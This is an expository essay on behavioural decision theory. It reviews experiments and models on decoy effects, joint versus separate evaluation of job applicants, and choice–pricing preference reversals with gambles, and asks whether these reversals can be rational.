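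A second set of experiments measured the gap in expected value as a percentage. When the gambles were described in words, the effect fell steadily as the gap widened. It was still detectable when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other, but not when one was worth four times as much. One pair at the twofold gap offered a 12% chance of 83 points or a 48% chance of 42, so anyone who chose the first because of a decoy gave up half the expected winnings. When the gambles were shown as grids, some effect remained even at the fourfold gap. The results at these wide gaps depend on excluding participants who often chose decoys. Expected value also only approximates what a gamble is worth to someone who likes or dislikes risk.

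The model predicts that the effect should shrink in this way, because even a noisy estimate reveals a large gap. Any account in which a decoy gives the target a small push predicts the same, because a small push changes only close choices. It is more telling that each gamble in the experiment served as the target equally often. The decoy therefore pushed people towards the worse gamble as often as towards the better one, and its position gave no information about which gamble was better. Participants received no feedback from which they could have learned this.

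Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, report a result that seems to support the model more directly. They repeated Wedell's experiment with 150 students and found that those who reversed towards the target more often also chose gambles with higher expected values, which they point out would be surprising if reversals were irrational. However, the main gambles were again almost equal in value, so a student could lose much only by choosing a decoy. Hao and Lewis did not count a pair of choices as a reversal if either choice was a decoy. Students who chose more decoys therefore had both lower expected winnings and fewer chances to reverse, which could produce the correlation even if reversing had no benefit.

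The main experiments tested decoys in ethical choices. In one, 51 students chose between rescue plans with Wedell's numbers, such as a 40% chance of saving 25 people or a 30% chance of saving 33. Of the switches students made between the two main plans within a pair, 84% were towards the target when the decoy was worse than the target on one feature, 76% when it was worse on both, and 33% with control decoys.

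Hao and Lewis then gave 475 people dilemmas with some non-numerical features. In one, they chose which prisoner a sheriff should release from an overcrowded jail, given each prisoner's motive for robbery and risk of reoffending. Reversals towards the target clearly outnumbered those away from it in four of the seven scenarios analysed, but were in the minority in two scenarios about buying goods from companies that treated their workers well or badly. Hao and Lewis suggest that one option was more popular in some scenarios, and that people rank motives or harms differently, so an option meant as a decoy may not be a decoy for everyone. A simulation that used rankings made by 57 students reproduced part of the variation between scenarios.

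Decoys can therefore work even when the choice involves no calculation that the chooser could get wrong. To apply the model to the sheriff, we have to assume that he is uncertain how much each consideration matters to him and that a third prisoner provides evidence about it. This is a larger assumption than noisy multiplication.

### Inference or side effect

Most psychological models of the decoy effect describe how people compare options but don't address whether this leads to good decisions. In a model by Usher and McClelland, people weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. The competitor has two large disadvantages, because both the target and the decoy beat it on its weak feature, while the target has only one. In decision field theory, attention moves at random between features, and similar options interact more strongly, so the target gains more than the competitor from looking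 better than the decoy. Soltani and colleagues give a neural basis for the earlier idea that a decoy works by widening the range of values on a feature. Neurons have limited firing rates, so the brain may rescale values to fit the range of the available options.

A model in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) requires even less. It ranks the options on each feature and weights the ranks by how much attention the feature gets. Suppose a shopper gives 40% of her attention to price, where the target is better, and 60% to quality, where the competitor is better. With two options, first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1.

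- The target scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.
- The competitor scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6.

Now add a decoy that comes second on price and last on quality, so that first place earns 3 points.

- The target scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4.
- The competitor scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

The shopper's preferred option changes, although she has inferred nothing and her attention has not moved. The rank-only chooser in the gambling example used the same sort of information, so choices from a few standard menus will reveal little about which rule someone is following. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* similarly criticises most studies for testing only a few fixed decoy positions. Models that predict the same choices at those positions may differ elsewhere.

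Howes and colleagues suggest that the process models may describe how the brain approximates the inference, and that many rules short of the optimum would still beat evaluating each option independently. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, also derives the decoy effect from the best response of an imperfectly informed chooser, who learns more about options that are easy to compare. The disagreement is over whether sensitivity to decoys improves decisions or is only a by-product of how people compare options.

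Making the arithmetic easier could show whether a chooser cares about expected value or follows a rule that scores ranks. If an experimenter printed the expected value beside each gamble, a chooser who cared about it would no longer need comparisons between gambles to estimate it, so the decoy effect should disappear, whereas it could survive under a rule that scores ranks. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, did something similar by giving people time. Their participants had to buy a fixed amount of petrol and kept whatever money they did not spend, so the best offer was the one with the lowest price per litre, which they had to work out. They could choose at once and revise their choice as often as they liked.

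In Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiments, participants favoured the target in the first few seconds. Over about 20 seconds many switched to the competitor, and the decoy's effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in the other. It remained large only when the target and competitor cost the same per litre. Gaudeul and Crosetto note that theories based on loss aversion or decision field theory predict a stable effect, so these results count against those theories. The results are equally consistent with a chooser whose estimates improve with time and with a crude shortcut that people later correct. They conflict with Chen and colleagues' agent, which usually estimated values first and compared features afterwards. Howes and colleagues also predict a compromise effect, but Gaudeul and Crosetto found the reverse.

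Experiments with deadlines are a weaker test of the model than they seem. Pettibone found in 2012 that the decoy effect grew as people got more time to view the options, from two seconds up to eight. Howes and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that time pressure causes more comparison mistakes while calculation noise stays the same. But time pressure presumably makes calculation noisier too, which would strengthen the effect in the model. The prediction depends on whether time pressure harms comparison or calculation more, and nobody measured the two separately.

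A better test would change what people believe about where the options come from. *A rational account of the repulsion effect* starts from cases in which a decoy makes the target less popular. If the same process seems to have produced the decoy and the target, a poor decoy suggests that the target is poor too. Inference can explain effects in both directions, and an account that flexible could explain almost anything after the fact. But it also implies that the direction of the effect should change with people's beliefs about where the options come from, even when the menu stays the same. The process models give no obvious reason to expect that.

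### Who chose the decoy?

Howes and colleagues link their two-thirds result to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the game-show host then opens another that hides no prize. She doubles her chances by switching to the last door, because the host knows where the prize is and avoids it. If he had opened a door at random and happened to find no prize, switching would make no difference.

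The decoy argument also depends on how the third option got onto the menu. The two-thirds figure assumes that D is a random draw that happened to be worse than B. If an experimenter instead tosses a coin to pick A or B and then adds a slightly worse copy of it, the presence of a worse copy of B is no evidence about whether B is better than A, and the probability stays at 1/2. Laboratory experiments are much closer to this second case. If a seller puts the decoy beside the product with the highest profit margin, a chooser who relies on the inference could do worse than one who ignores the decoy.

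A defender can reply that people bring habits from ordinary life, where most inferior options are not there to influence them. That is plausible, but the claim is now that the choices come from a habit that would maximise expected value in ordinary life, even though they do not maximise it in the experiment. To assess this claim, we need to know what that everyday environment is like.

The reversal rate depends partly on how closely good odds go with small prizes, or high quality with high prices. When Howes and colleagues made odds and prizes negatively correlated, the rate changed little until the correlation reached about −0.9. It then fell quickly and became negative at −1. They explain that at −1 all the gambles have the same expected value, so the decoy takes choices from the target. Under a perfect trade-off, no option could be worse than another on both features, so a chooser used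 to such an environment would never have met an ordinary decoy.

Wedell's experiment comes near that limit, though an ordinary market, with some overpriced goods and some bargains, need not. The five main gambles in his first experiment, which Hao and Lewis list, run from an 83% chance of $12 to a 30% chance of $33, and the correlation between their odds and prizes is about −0.96. When fitting his data, Howes and colleagues took the spread of odds and prizes from his gambles but set the correlation between them to zero. A chooser adapted to Wedell's gambles, instead of to the uncorrelated ones in the simulation, would probably reverse its choices less often.

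Even in a favourable environment, the best policy sometimes picks the worse gamble. In the rank-only illustration, the chooser takes the target even in the one menu out of six where it is the worse gamble. Farmer and colleagues suggest that a reversal can look irrational as a single choice and still be rational given the wider environment and the limits of the mind. This is reasonable if the chooser could not have done better with an acceptable amount of effort. It is less convincing for someone who can calculate on paper, since 0.83 × $12 and 0.67 × $15 take a few seconds to work out.

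Standard expected-utility theory allows no such uncertainty. An agent who knows the odds, the prizes and her own utilities also knows which gamble has the higher expected utility, so she has nothing to learn from a decoy. By that standard, the chooser in the model calculates imperfectly, but her values are as stable as the theory requires. Her information about which gamble best serves those values changes from menu to menu. If she never let a third option change her mind, her choices would satisfy menu independence, but she would win less in the environment that the model assumes.

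## Two job applicants judged together and apart: what a menu tells the chooser

Someone who calculates perfectly but lacks facts about her options can still learn about them from an option she does not want. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the classic example in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4. In a first-rate restaurant he would order steak, but he does not trust this one and orders salmon. The waiter then returns and apologises for not mentioning the snails and frog legs, at $4.50 each. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

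He violates menu independence, since he takes steak from the longer menu and salmon from the shorter one. But a kitchen that serves frog legs probably has a skilled cook. Suppose he values a good steak at 10, a bad steak at 2 and salmon, which is hard to ruin, at 6. If he thinks the kitchen has a 40% chance of being good, steak has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so he orders salmon. Now suppose that 60% of good kitchens serve frog legs but only 10% of poor ones do. Once he learns that this kitchen serves them, the chance that it is good rises to (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8. This raises the expected utility of steak to 8.4, so he orders it.

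His three utilities have stayed the same, and only the probability has changed. If the waiter returned once more to say the frog legs had sold out, the man would again be choosing between salmon and steak, but he should stay with steak because he would still know what the kitchen can cook.

### Hsee's applicants

Luce and Raiffa could stipulate what their diner believed. Psychologists have to measure what real people believe, and they have done so for joint–separate reversals. In these reversals, people who see two options side by side value one more highly, while people who see only one option at a time value the other more highly.

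Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer to work in a language called KY. The two applicants had the same degree from the students' own university but differed in two ways:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average (out of 5) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| KY programs written in the last two years | 10 | 70 |

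Some students saw both applicants and others saw only one, and all stated the salary they would pay. Students who saw both offered B a higher salary than A, although that difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.1). Among students who saw only one applicant, offers to A were higher than offers to B (p < 0.001). Each student took part in only one condition, so no student contradicted herself.

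Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but had little idea whether 70 KY programs was a lot. When he asked them to rate how clear an idea they had, on a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Seeing 10 next to 70 gave them a basis for comparison.

Hsee tested this by supplying the missing knowledge. He had another 202 students value one or both of two CD players, one with less distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other with room for 20 discs instead of 5. Students who saw both tended to offer more for the player with less distortion, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the 20-disc player. He told some of the students that most players on the market had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. In that group the reversal disappeared, and students offered more for the player with less distortion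 whether they saw one player or both.

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the applicants study with 896 Americans, who chose salaries on a scale with $10,000 steps. In separate judgement, the applicant with better grades was offered about one step more than the experienced applicant. In joint judgement, the two salaries were practically equal, so the order did not reverse. Nearly all of the change came from higher offers to the experienced applicant.

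### Passing the inference to someone else

There are two ways to understand these results. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, treat joint and separate evaluation as two basic modes of judgement and argue that unfamiliar attributes count for more in the joint mode. Alternatively, people may apply the same rule throughout, and only their beliefs differ between the two situations.

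An employer could produce the reversal while following one rule. Suppose she pays $40,000, plus $1,000 for each tenth of a grade point above 3.4 and $200 for each program an applicant has written above the average for applicants. She deducts at the same rates for anything below those levels. She does not know the average number of programs, so she estimates it from the applicants she sees. Applicant A has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs, while B has an average of 3.1 and has written 70.

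| Applicants she sees | Average she infers | Offer to A | Offer to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | $44,000 | – |
| B only | 70 | – | $37,000 |
| A and B | 40 | $38,000 | $43,000 |

If beliefs alone cause the reversal, it should also occur when people receive the estimated averages from someone else and never see a second applicant. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this in a 2014 experiment, which *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes. They used the grades and numbers of programs from the table and a fictitious language called YT.

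1. Participants in the first group saw A, B or both, and offered salaries. They also estimated the low, average and high numbers of YT programs among all the people applying for the job.
2. Each participant in the second group received one first-group participant's estimates as background information, and then offered a salary to a single applicant.

The first group's offers showed the usual reversal. That group's estimates differed widely depending on which applicants they had seen, and tended towards the numbers they had been shown. The second group's offers showed the same reversal. B did better than A when the estimates came from people who had seen both applicants, and worse when they came from people who had seen only one.

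The experiment shows that the inferences alone can produce a reversal, without any side-by-side comparison. It is weaker evidence that the first group relied on them. Those participants gave their estimates after setting salaries, so some may have chosen estimates to fit their offers. A stated average may also influence people more than a vague impression would. And under the simple rule in the table, A's offer should have fallen when B appeared, but in Wong and Feldman's results it hardly changed. Americans usually see grades on a four-point scale, so perhaps 4.9 out of 5 also looked better next to 3.0, which would have offset the fall.

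### Dynamic coherence

McKenzie and colleagues propose dynamic coherence as a different standard of consistency for cases like this. Menu independence concerns only choices, whereas dynamic coherence requires the change in choice to match the change in preferences that results from the setting's effect on beliefs. If the setting provides no information, beliefs should not change, and the two standards make the same demand.

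People can fail this test by changing their choices when their beliefs haven't changed, by changing them in the opposite direction from the one their beliefs support, or by reacting more strongly than their beliefs warrant. Since people can respond consistently to a foolish belief, McKenzie and colleagues also ask whether the inference was reasonable. It would be unreasonable, for example, to conclude from one applicant who had written 10 programs that nobody had ever written 11.

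*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* takes the stricter view that preference reversals are a clear bias, because one option cannot be both better and worse than another on the same scale. But it defines a reversal as a conflict between two "normatively equivalent" methods of asking. If one method gives people relevant facts that the other omits, the two are not equivalent, and the definition does not establish bias.

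One set of salaries may still be better than the other. In the invented example, using any one average for both applicants puts B $5,000 ahead of A, because B's 60 extra programs are worth $12,000 and A's better grades are worth $7,000. The separate offers reverse that order only because the employer infers a different average each time. Joint judgement gives the right ranking here, but only because each program is worth $200. If other applicants had written thousands of programs, a difference of 60 might be worth very little, and an employer who saw only 10 and 70 would overvalue it. Wong and Feldman conclude that it is still unclear which way of judging leads to better decisions.

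### What shoppers can infer from a decoy

In 1995 the economist Birger Wernerfelt applied similar reasoning to decoys. He described shoppers who know how their tastes compare with other people's, but not what the market offers. For example, a man of average build who doesn't understand foreign clothing sizes can still sensibly buy the middle one. If the shop has only sizes 40 and 44, he has no reason to prefer either. If it also has 48, he should take 44, even though his build hasn't changed. This shift toward the middle option is called the compromise effect.

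The beers in the 1982 decoy experiment can illustrate the same inference. A drinker of average tastes who sees only the beers rated 50 and 70 cannot tell which suits her. If she assumes that the beers on offer reflect what people buy, adding the decoy, rated 40, makes 50 the middle rating, so she should take the beer rated 50, which is the target.

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of the effect such inferences could explain. Participants compared their own tastes with other consumers' for several kinds of product. They then saw two or three products of each kind and estimated how each one's quality compared with everything on the market. The researchers used these answers to predict each person's choices, and recorded the actual choices a week later. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about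 half of the variation between kinds of product.

The measured beliefs do not explain the remaining third of the shift in choices, so on these figures people were only partly dynamically coherent. Some of that third may come from imprecise measurement. The two-thirds figure may be too high, because asking people to place products within a market could prompt an inference they would not otherwise have made. The average also combines decoy and compromise effects, so the share for decoys alone could be higher or lower.

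Wernerfelt's shoppers assume that the products on offer reflect the market. In 2008 the economist Emir Kamenica explained why they might be right. In his model, some shoppers know how much a feature is worth and others do not, and firms design their product lines with the informed shoppers in mind. An uninformed shopper can therefore learn about the feature's worth from the range on display, and the compromise effect arises even though every shopper is rational.

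Inference can also lead to choices that go round in a circle. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment, led by Johannes Müller-Trede, with sound systems that differed on three invented features:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only A and B, and gives the features similar weight, can reasonably infer that A is good on two and B on one, so she picks A. By the same reasoning she picks B over C, and C over A. A third of participants followed such cycles so consistently that fluctuating but transitive preferences cannot explain them, provided the fluctuations do not depend on the pair on offer. More than half did so in a second task where some of the figures were missing. These cycles are reasonable only if people forget the earlier pairs. Anyone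 who remembered all three systems would know that each comes first on one feature, second on another and last on the third, and would have no reason to choose in a cycle.

### Limits of the explanation

If people use menus to make up for missing knowledge, people who already know the market should rely on them less. Hsee's results with CD players fit this prediction, and McKenzie and colleagues cite early evidence that the decoy effect depends on how familiar a product is. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies of goods that included apartments and baked goods. Decoys and other changes of context swayed people less when they named the price they would pay than when they chose between options, as long as some feature tracked market prices, as floor area tracks rent. The paper proposes that naming a price makes people think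 of similar goods elsewhere. But people who chose between apartments presumably knew as much about rents as those who named a price, and the context still swayed them more, so ignorance of the market cannot be the whole explanation.

When a gamble is fully described, the other options give the chooser no further information about its odds or prize. An 83% chance of $12 is the same gamble whatever other gambles are on offer or typical. The decoy effect that Wedell found with such gambles therefore needs another explanation, such as noisy calculation of value.

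Even so, a full description of a gamble does not settle what counts as an attractive one. In *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*, McKenzie and Sher study a gamble with a chance of winning $9, which people rate as only moderately attractive. Other people rate the gamble much higher when it also carries a chance of losing 5 cents, although this makes it strictly worse. McKenzie and Sher argue that each gamble brings to mind a different set of gambles to compare it with. The one with the 5-cent loss is compared with gambles that have serious losses, so it looks excellent. On this account the ratings don't conflict, just as a tall jockey may be shorter than a short basketball player. This defence works less well for salaries, because a dollar is worth the same whichever applicants come to mind.

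As with gambles, the inference depends on where the options come from. Two applicants drawn at random from the pool are good evidence about it, but figures a researcher made up are not. An employer who knew the 10 and 70 were invented and still reversed her offers would be dynamically incoherent, because her offers would change even though her beliefs about the pool had not.

In Kamenica's model, a firm may add an expensive product that makes little money itself but increases demand for the others. A poor restaurant could likewise put frog legs on the menu to impress strangers. If 60% of poor kitchens did this, and the same proportion of good kitchens served frog legs, the diner's estimate that the kitchen was good should stay at 40%, and he should keep his salmon. If he did not know that poor kitchens did this, he would order steak and often regret it. His choice would still be dynamically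 coherent, because he would be mistaken about restaurants and not about what he likes.

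## Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A fully described bet leaves nothing to infer from the rest of the menu. Yet people often favour one of two such bets when they choose between them, and the other when they put a price on each. This is a choice–pricing reversal, which most of the literature simply calls "preference reversal". The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), used this pair of bets:

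| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of losing $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of losing $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose one bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, while a riskier bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but would want more money to give up the riskier one. If choices and prices both reflect how much a person values a bet, that person should ask at least as much for the bet they prefer.

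### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between a safer and a riskier bet in each of six pairs. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The stakes were imaginary. 127 of the students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Across all the pairs, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite only 3.1% of the time. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose. These ratings were as high when they reversed as when they did not, so indifference does not explain the result.

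Lichtenstein and Slovic then played the bets for real with 14 students, who could win up to $8. Each student went through all the choices and prices three times and was reminded of the earlier answers before giving a final one. Eleven of the 14 still reversed in some pairs. The usual reversal made up 32.1% of final answers and the opposite one 4.8%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

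The real-stakes experiment used a pricing procedure that later studies often repeated. After a student names her price for a bet, the experimenter draws a random cash offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, the student sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays the bet. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she gets for the sale, so exaggerating gains her nothing. If she asks $6 for a bet worth $4 to her, she can't accept an offer of $5.

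Grether and Plott expected the reversals to disappear under stricter controls and stronger incentives. The reversals persisted, and seemed even more common when people played for money. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga doubts that incentives had this effect, because researchers usually measure reversals as the share of people choosing the safer bet who then price the riskier one higher. If 50 people choose the safer bet and 25 of them reverse, the rate is 50%. If incentives lead only 35 people to choose the safer bet and 25 still reverse, the rate rises to 71%, although the number of people reversing is the same.

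### Separating the diagnoses

Several things could cause these reversals. People's preferences may be circular. They may give more weight to prizes when naming a price and to odds when choosing. The pricing procedure may lead them to misstate what a bet is worth to them, or they may make random errors.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people weigh the features of a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing. On their account, someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. This inflates the price of the riskier bet, which needs the larger adjustment. The same error doesn't arise in a choice between two bets, which has no such starting point.

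Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when it had the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on their prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the riskier bet higher (0.55) but not with how many chose the safer one (−0.03). In this experiment people gave buying prices, which were lower than selling prices, and the usual conflict fell to 27.1% of answers.

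In the 1980s, economists questioned the pricing procedure because its random cash offer turns each bet into part of a larger lottery. Someone who violates the independence axiom, as many people do with Allais's lotteries, may then have reason to name a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her.

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) removed the random offer. If a participant's payment depended on her prices, she played whichever bet she had priced higher, so only the order of her prices mattered. Participants still chose one bet and priced the other higher.

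The same experiment tested for circular preferences by adding a sure sum of money. Suppose a participant chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6. She then chooses between each bet and $3.75 in cash. Her prices imply that she should take the riskier bet over the cash and the cash over the safer bet.

| Riskier bet or cash? | Safer bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
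|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | Cash | Circular preferences | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Riskier bet priced too high | 66% |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | Safer bet priced too low | 6% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

Most reversals therefore happened because people priced the riskier bet higher than their own choices implied it was worth. Tversky and colleagues called this a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on the method used to elicit it.

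Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, raise two objections to this diagnosis. First, a cycle may appear only for certain sums of cash, which differ between people, so a preset sum could miss it. Second, participants had no incentive to state exact prices when only the order counted, so it is risky to call any price too high. The second objection does not explain away the reversals, because a participant with one stable ranking still had an incentive to price her preferred bet higher.

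### How a cycle could be reasoned

Economists had a reason to take circular preferences seriously. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they turned down. Large differences count for disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–70 | Tickets 71–100 |
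|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Safer bet | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Cash | $4 | $4 | $4 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let her square each difference and multiply it by the number of tickets.

- Between the riskier bet and cash, the bet is $8 better on 30 tickets (30 × 64 = 1,920) and $4 worse on 70 (70 × 16 = 1,120). She takes the riskier bet.
- Between cash and the safer bet, cash is $4 better on 30 tickets (30 × 16 = 480) and $2 worse on 70 (70 × 4 = 280). She takes the cash.
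- Between the two bets, the safer one is $6 better on 40 tickets (40 × 36 = 1,440) and $6 worse on 30 (30 × 36 = 1,080). She takes the safer bet.

Her preferences form a cycle, although she has followed the same rule each time and made no error. Under that rule, the riskier bet is worth $4.75 in cash to her and the safer one $3.63, so she would price the riskier bet higher and still choose the safer one. Her prices and choices are both honest, but no utility function can describe them because her preferences are intransitive.

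In an experiment published in 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found more cycles in the direction regret theory predicts than in the opposite direction. But only a minority of answers were cyclical, and Sopher and Gigliotti argued in 1993 that random error could have produced the imbalance.

Loomes and Pogrebna explain how random variation in people's choices can produce more cycles in one direction than the other, even if nobody's underlying preferences are circular. Suppose 100 people split evenly when choosing between the two bets and, on average, value both at the same sum. Their choices vary more for the riskier bet. When offered somewhat more than that sum in cash, they still take the riskier bet 27% of the time but the safer one only 7% of the time. If each choice is independent, the cycle that regret theory predicts has a probability of 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The opposite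 cycle has a probability of 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6%. A researcher might well count 12 cycles in one direction and 3 in the other, and that imbalance would be statistically significant on a standard test.

To get round this problem, Loomes and Pogrebna had people make the same choices repeatedly. In their second experiment, 184 people chose between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12, and between each bet and sums of cash. The repeated choices gave an estimate, for each person and each bet, of the sum at which the person was equally likely to take the bet or the cash. Thirteen people usually chose one bet but had a higher sum for the other, and 12 of these 13 reversals were in the direction regret theory predicts. A first experiment, with 101 people and slightly different bets, had produced ten such reversals, nine in that direction. Regret may therefore explain a few reversals,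 but far fewer than experiments usually find.

The best-known evidence for circular preferences is no stronger. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance of winning and taking 25 cents off the prize. Some people preferred the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked much alike, but preferred the better odds when they compared the first gamble with the last. Tversky had picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and found that much of the evidence was compatible with transitive preferences that fluctuate. For example, someone who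 ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her most frequent choices form a cycle even though each of her rankings is transitive.

### Random error and the scale of the answer

If random error can mimic a cycle, it might also produce the choice–pricing reversals themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose that everyone truly prefers one bet, that a share p of people prefer the safer one, and that errors sometimes flip people's choices and sometimes flip the order of their prices. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safer bet in both tasks, and d the share that favour the riskier bet in both. Let b be the share that choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and c the share that do the opposite. Whatever the two error rates are, the model implies

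p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, so p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

This result rules out the simple model but not every kind of error. Braga points out that in the model, pricing errors are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. But someone pricing a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32 might be so inattentive that she names a random price for each bet between zero and its prize. Three-quarters of the time, her price for the riskier bet would be above £8, and so higher than any price she could name for the safer one. In the remaining quarter, each price is equally likely to be the higher, so the riskier bet would get the higher price 87.5% of the time overall. Braga also tried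 a model in which people have several rankings and draw one at random for each decision. It can reproduce the usual imbalance, but only with assumptions about people's rankings that he finds hard to justify.

Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment is a stronger test, because participants also priced each bet four times. Taking each person's median price should remove most of the random error. With these prices, 117 people still showed the usual reversal and only one showed the opposite. People's choices between the riskier bet and cash implied an average value of £6.55, but their median prices for it averaged £18.32. For the safer bet the figures were much closer, at £8.18 and £8.87.

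The prices were also consistent. People who named high prices for one risky bet nearly always did so for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between a person's price for the risky bet and the value implied by her choices was only 0.17. People seem to use one fairly reliable method to price bets and another to choose between them.

The scale on which people answer may explain part of the difference. In 1986 MacCrimmon and Smith suggested that people are often unsure what a bet is worth and may name any price that is not obviously wrong. A price of £20 is possible for a bet with a £50 prize but absurd for one with a £12 prize, so people have more room to overprice the riskier bet. If they instead answered with a probability, such as the chance of winning £60 that would be as good as each bet, the imbalance should reverse. They could give any answer up to 70% for a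 70% chance of £15, but anything above 30% would be plainly wrong for a 30% chance of £40. Butler and Loomes found some evidence for this in 2007.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, compared money prices with valuations on a probability scale. In the probability version, participants started with cash and stated the lowest chance of winning a given prize that they would accept in exchange for the cash. A random draw then decided whether they made the swap, much as in the usual pricing procedure. Reversals were less common than with money prices. Collins and James could account for the remaining reversals using a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which the chance of an error depends on the odds and prizes of the bets.

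In their explanation, random error therefore contributes to the reversals, but only after the scale has changed. A better match between the two tasks does not show better judgement, because Collins and James found that participants who made more errors within a task could have fewer reversals between tasks. Blavatskyy's model cannot account for the most extreme reversals that Loomes and Pogrebna found, at least with the bets they used.

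### Where people look

If people weigh prizes more when pricing bets and odds more when choosing between them, their eye movements may reflect this. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people who made 100 choices and named 100 prices. In 37% of cases where the two bets had nearly equal average winnings, participants chose the safer bet both times they saw the pair and then priced the riskier one higher. They did the opposite in less than 1% of cases.

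To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues counted looks only at the bet on the left of the screen, which was identical in both tasks. When choosing, people looked at its probability 4.3 times on average and at its prize 3.9 times. When pricing, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and at the prize 6.7 times. The shift is in the expected direction but small compared with the average gap of $10.37 between the two prices in pairs where people had chosen the safer bet twice.

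Kim and colleagues acknowledge that how much people look at a feature is an imperfect measure of how much weight they give it. Participants' prices implied that they weighed odds and prizes almost equally, even though they looked more at the prizes. People may also look more at whatever already matters to them, in which case the looking does not cause the reversal. One test would be to make people look equally at both features, which should reduce reversals if attention causes them. In an earlier study, Johnson and colleagues wrote the odds as awkward fractions such as 399/456. People then spent a larger share of their time on the odds but reversed more often. Perhaps they looked longer because the fractions were hard to use, and then relied on the prizes.

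### Can anything excuse the reversal?

The explanations that excused the reversals with decoys and job applicants are much weaker here. A decoy can help someone who calculates badly, and a second applicant can show an employer what is typical. But asking for a price instead of a choice gives people no information about the bets, and the conflict between their answers persists when the questions are repeated.

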